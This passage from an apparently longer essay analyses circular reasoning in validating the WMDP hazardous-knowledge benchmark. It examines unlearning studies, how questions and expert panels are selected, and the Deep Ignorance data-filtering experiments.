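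*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes an unlearned model that kept repeating the word "always" when asked about the professions of an invented author's parents. Three standard measures of remaining knowledge were all zero, which would normally count as perfect forgetting. Another model scored low on the same measures but replied "She mainly writes in English", which was the fact it should have forgotten. The paper criticises researchers for rarely examining whether such measures are valid. But on WMDP it follows the usual convention and treats accuracy closer to 25% as stronger unlearning, although a model that could only repeat one word might well score 25% too.

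*EvoMU* goes further by describing the forget set as the WMDP biology questions, which it turns into prompts for training the model. The paper says it used the benchmark's official split, but it does not describe dividing the questions between training and testing. If the same questions served both purposes, the model was trained to stop giving the right answers to the questions later used to test whether it had forgotten the subject. It could pass that test while keeping everything else it knew about the subject. Li and colleagues had avoided this problem by keeping the questions out of training.

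*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) may be another case. It also calls WMDP, with its 3,668 questions, the "target forget set". This could be loose wording for the documents that Li and colleagues released alongside the questions, but the difference is important enough that a paper should state which is meant.

Other papers make weaker claims. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes a way to make models refuse questions on chosen topics, describes WMDP as measuring whether a model can be kept from disclosing dangerous information. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* refers to suppressing a capability. On either description, a model that keeps the knowledge but never shows it counts as a success. Suppression is a sensible goal for a developer, but a model that still has the knowledge cannot serve as the ignorant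 group in a validation study.

Explicit examples of the full circle are harder to find. *EvoMU*, *Unlearners Can Lie* and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* use the drop in WMDP scores to compare methods, not to show that WMDP is valid. The WMDP paper is the only clear case in this group, though a handful of papers is too few to show how common the practice is. The circle can also form across papers. If a later author cites Li and colleagues for the claim that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, then uses WMDP to conclude that a model lacks that knowledge, the conclusion rests partly on an earlier drop in the scores of unlearned models.

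### Choosing the lowest score

Unlearning methods have many settings, and researchers usually try several before reporting a result. If they choose the setting with the lowest WMDP score and report that same score, some of the apparent forgetting will be due to chance.

The current version of WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,273), or about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose a team tries 20 settings, none of which has any effect, and their scores vary independently around 65%. The lowest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the team would report a drop of roughly 2.5 points from a method that does nothing. *EvoMU* tests 65 candidate training objectives in each run, and the lowest of 65 such scores would be about 3 points too low.

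These figures are probably too high for real searches. Settings applied to the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores differ less by chance. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from choosing the best of 20 would be halved, to about 1.25 points.

Luck on this scale cannot explain the WMDP paper's main result. Li and colleagues searched widely over the layer to alter, the length of training and the weight given to preserving other knowledge, and compared the candidates by their WMDP and MMLU scores. Even a search over hundreds of useless settings would produce a spurious drop of only a few points, while Zephyr-7B's biology score fell by 36 points.

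Luck matters much more when researchers compare one successful method with another. In the experiments that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *UnlearningSoup*, the training loss moved steadily in one direction while test performance first improved and then got worse. Researchers cannot tell from the training loss when to stop, so they keep training new versions and checking the test scores. Yang and colleagues propose averaging the weights of several unlearned models instead, which saves a good deal of computing, but they still choose among the averages by the metrics they report.

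Several of their gains on WMDP are about one percentage point. For example, averaging lowered the LUNAR method's combined biology and cybersecurity score from 27.0% to 26.0%. Two models that guessed independently on every question would typically differ by about that much. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* likewise reports 26% in biology for its own methods and 27% for several rivals. When scores are this close to 25%, the benchmark can barely measure further forgetting, and small differences in rank mean very little.

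Scoring models on questions that weren't used to choose the settings would correct this kind of error, but the score would be less precise. If a team chose its settings on half of the questions and reported the score on the other half, the standard error would be about 1.9 points instead of 1.3.

New questions in the same format would not show whether the chosen setting had removed knowledge or only disrupted the model's answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 53% of the questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 65%. One setting removes half of that knowledge and lowers the score to 45%. Another removes nothing but makes the model answer at random whenever a question mentions a virus, which lowers the score to 25%. If both leave scores on general tests unchanged, picking the setting with the lowest WMDP score would select the one that removed nothing. New questions would again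 give scores of about 45% and 25%, so the error would go unnoticed. The 122 withheld questions were of this kind, so they could rule out a lucky result but not a disrupted model.

General tests reveal some of these failures. Li and colleagues report two results for SCRUB, a rival method, apparently from different settings. The two versions of Zephyr-7B scored 45.2% and 43.4% on WMDP biology, so by that measure they belong in the same group. On MT-Bench they scored 7.09 and 1.43. Selecting on the biology score alone would have favoured the second version, even though it could barely hold a conversation.

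*EvoMU* gives some evidence of what selection can do beyond luck. Its search on WMDP found a training objective that lowered biology accuracy from 73% to 25%. An objective that the researchers had found on a different benchmark, about invented authors, lowered it to 33% when applied to WMDP unchanged. Luck would not readily produce a gap of 8 points, so the search on WMDP probably found an objective that does lower accuracy further. But the model from that search also scored 53% on MMLU, compared with 62% for the other, so the extra fall in biology accuracy may reflect broader damage as much as more complete forgetting.

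### Models labelled dangerous because their scores rose

The same mistake can happen in reverse. A team fine-tunes a model, sees its WMDP score rise, calls the model more dangerous, and then cites the rise as evidence that WMDP measures danger. Here too, the team has used the score to decide which group the model belongs to.

With fine-tuning, the team can at least avoid circularity by describing the training text without mentioning any score. A model trained on papers about a hazardous topic differs from one that was not, whatever their benchmark scores. The team loses this advantage if it trains on the benchmark's questions, or if it tries several training runs and labels a model "dangerous" only if its score rose.

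Li and colleagues avoided this version of the mistake. They suggest that a score above some threshold could trigger a fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. The score would then determine only which models to examine, and the experts could still disagree with it.

Unlearning papers are often less careful when a score recovers. *EvoMU* fine-tuned unlearned models for 1,000 steps on a random 20% of the forget set and tracked their WMDP biology accuracy. It interpreted rising accuracy as the return of hidden knowledge. Its own model's score stayed nearly flat for about 800 steps, while two rival models' scores recovered quickly, so the paper concluded that its model had forgotten the data more thoroughly.

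If the forget set was the benchmark itself, memorisation is a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise. A model that memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%, which is 15 points above chance, without recovering any knowledge of biology. The slow recovery of *EvoMU*'s own model is also ambiguous, since a model whose ability to answer questions was more badly damaged might take longer to repair.

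In Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment, the cybersecurity score of a model called Mistral-7B recovered after further training, but the paper is inconsistent about the training text. The body says it was the retain set, a collection of harmless material on subjects such as databases and web development. The caption to the results says it was the forget set, which consists of text on hacking. The difference matters because the same rise in the score would have a different explanation in each case. If harmless text restored the score, the model had probably kept the knowledge all along, and it was wrong to call it ignorant when its score was low. If text on hacking restored it, the model may have learned the material again from scratch.

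## Questions and experts selected by the scores later compared

The circularity that affects unlearned models can also affect comparisons between human experts and novices, even when expertise is defined independently of the benchmark, such as by a doctorate in virology. Researchers may still choose the questions by looking at how experts answered them, or choose among the experts by looking at who did well. In either case, part of the gap between the groups comes from that selection.

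### Keeping the questions that experts get right

Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions and give them to two experts and three novices. The experts have doctorates, but the questions are so poor that expertise doesn't help, and each of the five people answers a random half correctly. The researchers want questions that require expertise, so they keep each one that both experts got right and at least two novices got wrong.

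Both experts get a given question right with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. At least two of the three novices get it wrong with probability 1/2, because a majority of people answering at random is as likely to be wrong as right. A question therefore survives with probability 1/8, and about 125 of the 1,000 remain. The experts score 100% on these, since the rule discarded every question that either of them missed. The novices score 25%. Four of their eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers pass the rule. All three novices are wrong in one of these patterns and exactly one is right in each of the other three, so three of the twelve answers are correct.

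New experts and new novices would both score about 50% on the finished test's 125 questions, even though the test seems to separate experts from novices by 75 points.

A milder rule also creates a gap between experts and novices. Benchmark makers may drop questions that expert reviewers get wrong, because the answer key could be mistaken. In the random example, this leaves 250 questions on which the reviewers score 100% and the novices 50%. The rule may be a sound way to clean an answer key, but those reviewers can no longer serve as the expert group.

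| Rule for keeping a question | Questions kept | Original experts | Original novices | New people of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both experts right | 250 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Both experts right, at least two novices wrong | 125 | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Exactly three of the five people right | 313 | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The last rule also uses scores, but it does not depend on who gave which answer, so it favours neither group. Discarding shortcut questions, which a model can answer from the options alone, also need not create a gap if the models used to find them belong to neither group.

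GPQA Diamond, a well-known subset of the science benchmark GPQA, was chosen by almost the same rule as the 125 questions, although GPQA does not test for hazards. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour on average. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly.

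The difference between the groups is real, because it appears across all 448 questions, but the selection would still exaggerate it. If every question were equally hard, and each had two experts with a 65% chance of answering correctly and three non-experts with a 34% chance, about 31% of the questions would survive. On those, the same experts would score 100% and the same non-experts about 20%, so a true gap of 31 points would become one of 80. GPQA kept 44% of its questions, which suggests that experts find some questions much easier than others. New experts would therefore probably score above 65% on Diamond, but there is no reason to expect 100%.

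Diamond's selection rule is a sensible way to find hard questions with trustworthy answers. But anyone who wants to show that GPQA measures expertise should cite the accuracies from the full set, which are 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts.

Testing new respondents would expose a gap that came from luck, but it would not reveal that selection had changed what the test measures. Suppose half of a pool of questions concern laboratory judgement, on which experts score 60% and novices 40%, and half concern terminology, on which experts score 90% and novices 30%. The rule from the random example would keep about 23% of the laboratory questions and 64% of the terminology questions, so terminology would make up nearly three quarters of the finished test. New experts would score about 82% and new novices about 33%. That gap is real, but most of it now reflects knowledge of terminology. Detecting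 the change requires comparing the content of the surviving questions with that of the original pool.

### Double dipping

Choosing questions using the same answers that are later compared is also double dipping, the error in the earlier example of quiet and active nerve cells. Neuroscientists can make the same error when they choose which parts of the brain to study. A scan records activity at many points, and researchers often pick a region that responded strongly and then analyse the response there. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) gave the classic warning in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, where they applied widely used methods to noise that contained no effect, and effects appeared anyway.

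A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. It simulates four experimental conditions, A to D, and selects a region by how much more strongly it responds to A than to D. Although the true responses to A and B are identical, A appears to produce a stronger response than B in the selected region (p < 0.01). This is because noise that raised a point's response to A made the point more likely to be selected, while noise in B had no effect on selection. Defining the region with independent data removes the distortion.

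In the random example, condition A corresponds to the experts whose answers selected the questions, D to the novices on the same panel, and B to new experts who know as much as the first. The first experts outscore the new ones only because questions were kept based on the first experts' lucky guesses.

The journalist Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's team examined a year of brain-scanning papers from five leading journals. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) had made this error, known as double dipping, at least once.

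Using data twice is not always a mistake, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket claims that it is. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, like Makin and Orban de Xivry, allow it when the results are independent of the selection. Keeping only questions with exactly three correct answers meets this condition because it creates no expected gap between equally able groups.

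### How a group of experts comes to depend on scores

Researchers who doubt their recruits' credentials may set an entrance quiz. If the quiz resembles the benchmark, the expert group is defined by a score much like the one later compared. Suppose that applicants have an even chance of answering any question correctly and need 14 correct answers out of 20 to pass the quiz. About 6% will pass by luck, and they will average around 72% on the quiz but 50% on the benchmark.

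Testing the selected experts on new questions corrects for luck but not for a consistent skill at this type of question, as with models grouped by half of their answers. Selecting experts with a quiz of virology puzzles produces a group that is good at virology puzzles, whether or not its members would be useful in a laboratory.

*ABC-Bench* selected its experts by credentials instead. It required a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Recruits also needed at least one year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of programming in Python, and the researchers checked their résumés. The paper concedes that nobody agrees on exactly who is an "expert" and that other kinds of expert would score differently, which is a limitation but doesn't make the selection circular.

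Question writers make poor members of the expert group because they already know the official answers. If ten experts each wrote a tenth of a test and could answer half of the others' questions, each would score 55%. With only two experts, each writing half, the score would be 75%. Leaving writers' own questions out of their scores removes most of the advantage, though colleagues from the same laboratory may still share a writer's sources and habits.

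Dropping experts who score badly can also make the analysis circular, even if the reason is that a low score may mean someone didn't try. Makin and Orban de Xivry list the removal of "outliers" among the common forms of circular analysis. If ten experts' scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the lowest three raises the average by nearly half a standard deviation.

The *ABC-Bench* team excluded two submissions because they were incomplete. Incompleteness is a better reason for exclusion than a low score, although people who are stuck are presumably more likely to stop early. Because the team reported the exclusions, readers can estimate their possible effect. Fragment Design, one of the benchmark's three tasks, involves designing short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence, and 12 experts averaged 33% on it. If both excluded submissions had been for this task and scored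 zero, the average would have been about 28%.

The choice of which expert score to report can matter far more. The published mean, standard error and percentile ranks for Fragment Design fit a group in which seven experts scored zero, four scored 75% and one scored 100%. The same 12 people would then give an expert baseline of 0% by the median, 33% by the mean and 100% by the best attempt. The paper's headline result is that every model beat the median expert, which on this task was almost no hurdle at all. (The models beat the mean there too.)

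*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing machine-learning experiments rather than a hazard. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. The strongest model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The choice is cautious for their purpose because it makes the human standard harder to beat. But in known-groups validation, comparing the best expert with the average novice would exaggerate the gap between the groups. Comparing the best of each group can also mislead if the groups differ in size. If experts and novices were equally able, the best of ten experts would still score on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of three novices only 0.85, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

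### Questions matched to each expert's specialty

Biologists specialise, and someone who has spent a career on influenza may know little about poxviruses. Some baselines allow for this by giving each expert only the questions in their own area. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, gives results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The test has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. All 13 models in the report answered every question and scored between 48.3% and 61%. The human reference point is 31%, which SecureBio says is higher than the median score of expert biologists. But each of those biologists answered only a subset of the questions suited to their expertise.

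Matching experts to questions by specialty is legitimate because a person's specialty comes from their work, not from their answers. It is also a fairer test of the benchmark, because the prediction in known-groups validation is that experience in a field helps with questions about that field. If an influenza specialist did no better than a novice on questions about poxviruses, researchers would learn little about whether the questions were good.

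Matching experts to questions in their own field changes what the comparison means. Suppose a test covers three fields equally, experts score 40% in their own field and 20% in the other two, and novices score 20% throughout. Experts lead by 20 points on matched questions, but on the whole test they would average about 27% and lead by about 7 points. The 20-point gap shows that specialised knowledge helps, but a single expert taking the full test would have only the 7-point lead.

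The Beam comparison pits models that took the whole test against something like a panel of specialists, each of whom answered only part of it. A single biologist would probably score lower on all 100 questions than on those matched to their expertise, so the models probably outscore any one person by more than the published figures suggest. Reflection notes that the human figure comes from expert-specific subsets. If novices joined the comparison, they would have to answer the same subsets, or a difference in difficulty between subsets could be mistaken for a difference in expertise.

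The matching becomes circular if experts can declare their specialty after seeing the questions. Someone who would get 50 out of 100 questions right could decline 20 of those they would get wrong as outside their field. Their score would then rise from 50% to 62.5% (50 out of 80), with no change in what they know.

### Separate panels and full reporting

A simple remedy for most of these problems is to write the rules down before anyone takes the test. The rules should cover what qualifies someone as an expert, how researchers will assign specialties, which summary of the scores they will report and what would justify excluding a result. Researchers can still drop an expert under such rules for ignoring the instructions, but not merely for doing badly.

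The experts and novices who help select the questions should be different people from those who take the finished test, but with the same kinds of credentials. A small second panel is enough to expose a spurious gap. In the random example, the difference between the average scores of two new experts and three new novices on 125 questions would have a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone would almost never produce a 75-point gap. Estimating how well experts in general would do takes many more people because, as the Fragment Design scores suggest, real experts vary so much.

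If there are too few experts for two panels, researchers can repeat the selection once for each participant, leaving out that person's answers, and score the person only on the questions that the others' answers selected. In the random example, this would bring everyone's score back to about 50%. However, each person is scored on a slightly different set of questions, and none of these sets exactly matches the published test.

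Finally, the researchers should report how many people they recruited, how many started, how many finished, and whom they excluded and why. Giving the result with and without the exclusions would show whether the gap depends on them.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what AI developers should disclose when they report a new model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks. Most of its 28 criteria have a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. Three of the criteria apply to human baselines.

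| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including experts' fields and their education or experience | How they were recruited, and anything about recruitment likely to bias the sample |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the models' test |
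| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and any problems during testing |

The developer must put these details in the model report itself, even if another organisation collected the baseline. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer some other way to interpret the score.

Several of the requirements would help expose a circular comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite recruiting experts from a single research group as an example of sampling bias, and matching questions to expertise as an example of a difference that developers must disclose. A developer who used the best attempt would have to justify that choice. If a model took only part of a longer test, the developer must also state the original's length and explain how they chose the subset to earn full credit. In one of the standard's example answers,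 three experts take part in a pilot to set the time limit, and none of them joins the baseline.

However, the baseline criteria do not explicitly cover whether researchers dropped low scorers, or whether the experts being compared had also helped select the questions. McCaslin and colleagues also designed the standard to grade reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so a developer who fully described a circular comparison could still earn full credit.

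Some developers do not provide even the minimum. Reflection discloses the matching in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but its account of the test omits the number of experts and the time they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

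Reporting is patchy outside hazard testing too. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that work with both images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

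## Defining the low-knowledge group by training data

A developer who removes the documents on a topic before training can label the model "low knowledge" without running the benchmark, just as a researcher can identify virologists by their doctorates without testing them. The label is based on the training data, so the model's later benchmark score can't change it.

Data filtering also avoids one of the main doubts about unlearning, which is that the extra training may have only disrupted the model's answers on the topic. A filtered model trains normally on the remaining text, so it has no special reason to fail when a question mentions a virus. But the filter may miss documents, and the model may get less practice at exam questions or learn too little ordinary science to do well on any biology test.

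### One model, trained with and without the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created low-knowledge models of this kind for WMDP's biology questions. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and varied only the training text. At this modest size, the computing contract for all the training runs came to $476,000, although unlearning researchers usually rule out retraining as too expensive.

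Training had two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text from about 410 million documents. The second, called annealing, used another 50 billion tokens, half of them web text and the rest mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The researchers repeated some documents for the filtered models so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

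The filter had two stages. The first kept any document that contained fewer than two of the 6,178 technical terms on a blocklist. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. In the second, a small language model trained as a classifier examined the remaining documents and kept those it judged harmless.

The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 34.5 million in the first training stage alone. The "weak filter" did the same in the first stage and used the classifier only for annealing. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last 9% of their training. This table gives the share of documents removed and the resulting WMDP biology scores, with shortcut questions in a separate column.

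| Model | Removed, first stage | Removed, annealing | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The scores fell as known-groups validation predicts, and the filtering did little harm to performance elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad academic test, the unfiltered model scored 44.92%, the weak-filter model 44.82% and the strong-filter model 43.21%.

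The filtered models are "low knowledge" only to the extent that the filter caught the relevant text. The researchers tested the blocklist on labelled papers they had not used to build it, and on versions of those papers rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. It flagged 98.02% of the documents on WMDP's topics. At that rate, a fact that appeared in 500 papers would still survive in about ten of them.

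When the researchers added web pages to this test, the rate rose from 98.02% to 98.21%, but the rise is no evidence that the blocklist works on web pages. They had drawn those pages from the ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any. Counting all 1,027 on-topic web pages as caught accounts for the entire rise. This is another, smaller circular group definition, and it prevents the test from measuring how much relevant web text the blocklist missed. The blocklist would have missed a short forum post that explained one fact and used only one listed term.

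### Two checks on the filtered models

The filter might also have removed many exam-style documents, leaving the filtered models worse at multiple choice. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after using the blocklist to remove any biology research. If lack of practice explained the gap, the weak-filter model should have gained more. On the 868 questions without shortcuts, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap stayed at just under 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the low score most likely reflects a real lack of knowledge.

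The check is a good one, but the practice documents excluded the topic at issue. It therefore could not rule out that a filtered model handles multiple choice well in general but poorly on questions about viruses.

Another experiment in the paper addresses that possibility better. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 new questions from abstracts in WMDP's biology forget set, then tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. They could evidently handle questions about dangerous biology once they had the facts, so they probably lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them.

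Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, tended to get the questions wrong even when the abstract they were given contained the answer. Disruption by topic would produce this result, and it is the rival explanation that has been hard to rule out for unlearned models. A model could answer some open-book questions by matching words between the abstract and the options, but not if any mention of a pathogen disrupted it.

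The filtered models also give a rough idea of how a model that lacks the knowledge should score. They got about 40% on the full set of questions despite never training on most of the relevant documents. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on the same test, though it had started well above O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and some knowledge may have leaked through the filter. But when O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their own unfiltered model, its multiple-choice scores also fell below those of the filtered models. If unlearning is supposed to leave a model as though it had never trained on the material, a score near 25% may be too low, and the extra drop may be due to damage to the model.

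### What the shortcut questions contribute

O'Brien and colleagues found the shortcut questions by showing three outside models only the four answer options. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B picked the right answer 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%, whereas three random guessers would all be right on only about 20. Some of the cues are crude; always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

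The outside models could also have benefited from remembering the published test. The researchers included Llama 3.3 partly because its stated training cutoff, December 2023, is before WMDP's release.

None of the three models belonged to the groups being compared, so the selection did not itself create a gap between those groups, whereas an expert panel that chooses its own questions does. If the researchers had instead dropped the questions that their filtered model could guess from the options, that selection alone would have lowered its score.

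The unfiltered model answered 672 questions correctly and the weak-filter model 524, a difference of 148. Shortcut questions account for 67 of these and the other questions for 81. So the 32% of questions that have shortcuts supply about 45% of the gap. For the strong filter the share is larger, at about 57%. (The strong-filter model's scores on the two subsets imply 39.28% overall, slightly below the published 39.91%, but a discrepancy of eight questions makes little difference here.)

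A model that can answer a question without reading it may still need biology to do so, so it would be wrong to conclude that 45% of the gap is spurious. One of the paper's examples asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves. The correct option is the longest, which anyone could use as a clue. It is also the only option that describes something influenza viruses really do, but recognizing that requires knowledge of virology. If models relied only on the length or style of the options, filtering out biology papers should not have changed the score on the shortcut questions, but that score fell by 16.5 points with the weak filter and 24.2 with the strong one.

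The shortcut questions were also easier, so the unfiltered model's accuracy on them had further to fall. The weak filter removed about a third of that model's accuracy above 25% on the shortcut questions and about half on the rest. By this measure, the missing documents had a larger effect on the questions that a model has to read, which is evidence in favor of the benchmark.

On the safest reading, nearly half of the headline gap comes from questions where it is unclear what a right answer reflects. The gap of 9.3 points on the other 868 questions is therefore the better figure to cite from this experiment in support of WMDP. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, that gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Chance differences between training runs could also affect the gap, but the four filtered models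 reported in an appendix, one for each combination of one-stage and two-stage filtering, all scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on these questions, against 43.0% for the unfiltered model.

Even those scores are well above 25%. The researchers also tested the 1,076 suitable questions in a format that scores each option separately, so that the model cannot compare them. The unfiltered model got 36.3%, and the four filtered models got between 24.4% and 26.8%, no better than guessing. Multiple choice therefore seems to give a filtered model around 10 points that do not depend on the missing documents. These points may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, or from weaker cues that the search for shortcuts did not catch.

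### What still ties the filter to WMDP

Model scores did not determine which models went into O'Brien and colleagues' low-knowledge group, so the definition is not strictly circular. But it still depends on WMDP through the blocklist and the classifier. To make the blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They kept a term only if papers on WMDP's topics supplied a large enough share of its occurrences. The forget set, which includes the papers that WMDP's question writers worked from, also provided the classifier's main examples of what to remove.

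The low-knowledge group therefore consists of models that did not train on text resembling the sources of the test. These models should score low whether or not the test has anything to do with danger. If a teacher writes a quiz from ten cookery books and then removes those books, and others like them, from the school library, new pupils will score low. The teacher would learn that the quiz tests what is in the books, but not whether high scorers can cook. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took WMDP as their target instead of working out which knowledge is unacceptable.

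Still, the result is good evidence that WMDP's biology score depends on knowledge from a particular literature, and not only on general test-taking skill. The unlearning experiments could not establish even that, because disrupting the model would have produced the same scores.

The training mix is also linked to the test. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a strong unfiltered model to compare against, so they "indirectly optimize for WMDP-Bio performance" by putting more scientific text into the annealing stage than the open recipe they were following did. They also trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the test. Both choices are sensible, since filtering could not be expected to lower a score of 25%, which is what guessing would give. They do not affect which model gets which label, but they probably widen the gap between the two models' scores, because the extra scientific text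 is the kind that the filter removes. Filtering a more typical training mix might have lowered the score by less than 11.6 points.

The benchmark seems to have had little influence on the filter's settings. The researchers tuned the blocklist on labelled documents, without using any model's benchmark score, and they deliberately did little tuning of the classifier. Every filter combination they report lowered the benchmark score, so it hardly matters which ones they featured.

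A filter could instead have started from a threat model. Biosecurity specialists who had never seen WMDP would list the steps of an attack and decide which kinds of document would help someone carry out each step. They would label a sample of documents by that standard, train a classifier on the labels and fix its settings before any model was tested.

Such a filter would probably remove quite different documents. A random sample of 100 terms from O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "hematopoiesis" (blood cell formation) and "elvitegravir" (an HIV drug). These terms are common in the literature behind the questions, but a specialist thinking about attacks would have little reason to list them. That specialist would also want to remove material that WMDP doesn't cover, because the benchmark's makers deliberately left out the most dangerous knowledge.

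The WMDP score would probably fall less under the specialists' filter, but the fall would be better evidence because it would mean that the people who wrote the questions and the people who chose the documents had independently identified overlapping knowledge. If the score stayed high, the questions might be harmless or the filter might have let hazardous documents through. The researchers could examine the questions that the filtered model still answered correctly to find out why.

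It would also help to train a control model on data from which the researchers had removed a similar amount of harmless virology, such as papers on routine diagnosis, but not the dangerous material. If its WMDP score fell just as far, the benchmark would appear to test virology in general. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released include no such control.

### When the removed text does not cover the questions

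A training record can identify a model as lacking the knowledge a test measures only if the text missing from its training would have taught that knowledge. This is plausible for WMDP's biology questions, because the forget set came from the question writers' own sources. It is much more doubtful for the cybersecurity questions, since Hu and colleagues' word search found a match for only 46.1% of them, compared with 92.9% of the biology questions.

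Some of that difference may be due only to the sizes of the two sets. The biology set has more than 24,000 papers and the cybersecurity set has about 1,000 documents, so almost any technical word is more likely to appear in the biology set.

A shared word is also weak evidence of shared knowledge, so Hu and colleagues examined five of the cybersecurity matches and found that four were coincidences. One question asks where to put a safeguard relative to a "return address" in computer memory, but the matching document uses "address" for network devices' hardware identifiers. Another match depended on the word "special", which appears in the document only as part of "specially". In the one genuine match, the question asks for a command in a hacking tool, and the document shows the same command with a different setting.

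From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set teaches "roughly 10-15%" of the cybersecurity questions. This is only a guess. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, which is below their range. One genuine match in five gives a standard 95% interval of under 1% to about 72% for the true rate of genuine matches, so the share of questions taught could be anywhere from almost none to about a third. The five were also the first matches in the question order, not a random sample. The word search may have missed some real connections, because a document could teach the answer to a question without sharing any long word with it.

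The unlearning results for SHRED are consistent with a small overlap. SHRED targets the specific content of the forget set, and it lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points when it left general ability largely intact. The WMDP paper's method, which disturbs the model's activations on the whole subject, lowered the same model's score by 18 points.

If the forget set teaches 15% of the questions, and the model answered all of them correctly, then removing that knowledge and leaving it to guess would lower its score by 0.15 × 75, or about 11 points. If it did no better on those questions than on the others, the loss would be under 3 points. On Hu and colleagues' estimate, the forget set's content could not account for a fall of 18 points. At the top of the wider interval, with a third of the questions taught, it could just about account for it.

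Hu and colleagues attribute the larger falls to disruption of the model's reasoning about the subject. But Li and colleagues intended their method to generalize from a limited sample to a whole domain, so it might also have removed knowledge that the sample never contained. Hu and colleagues accept that either cause can produce a deeper fall. Their own method, SHRED, may have moved the score so little because it failed to remove what the forget set did teach. More aggressive settings lowered the cybersecurity score further, but the MMLU score collapsed too.

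Both a small and a large fall in score are problems for known-groups validation. A small fall does not count against the benchmark if the forget set never covered most of the questions. A model whose score falls by 18 points has probably lost something else as well, and the forget set cannot be used to identify what. The group criterion implies a small difference between groups, so a large one suggests that the criterion misdescribes the group, even though a larger difference usually looks like better support for a test.

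Hu and colleagues still consider WMDP useful for safety evaluation. They think the cybersecurity questions measure "domain capability rather than corpus-specific memorization", which is arguably what a hazard benchmark should measure. Their analysis covers only the forget set, and a filter built from a forget set can remove much more text than the set contains. O'Brien and colleagues started from some 24,000 papers and removed tens of millions of documents that shared the papers' vocabulary. A cybersecurity filter built this way might cover the questions better than the 1,000 documents do, but that would need checking before anyone used the filtered model as the low-knowledge group.

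### Kimi K3.1 Pro

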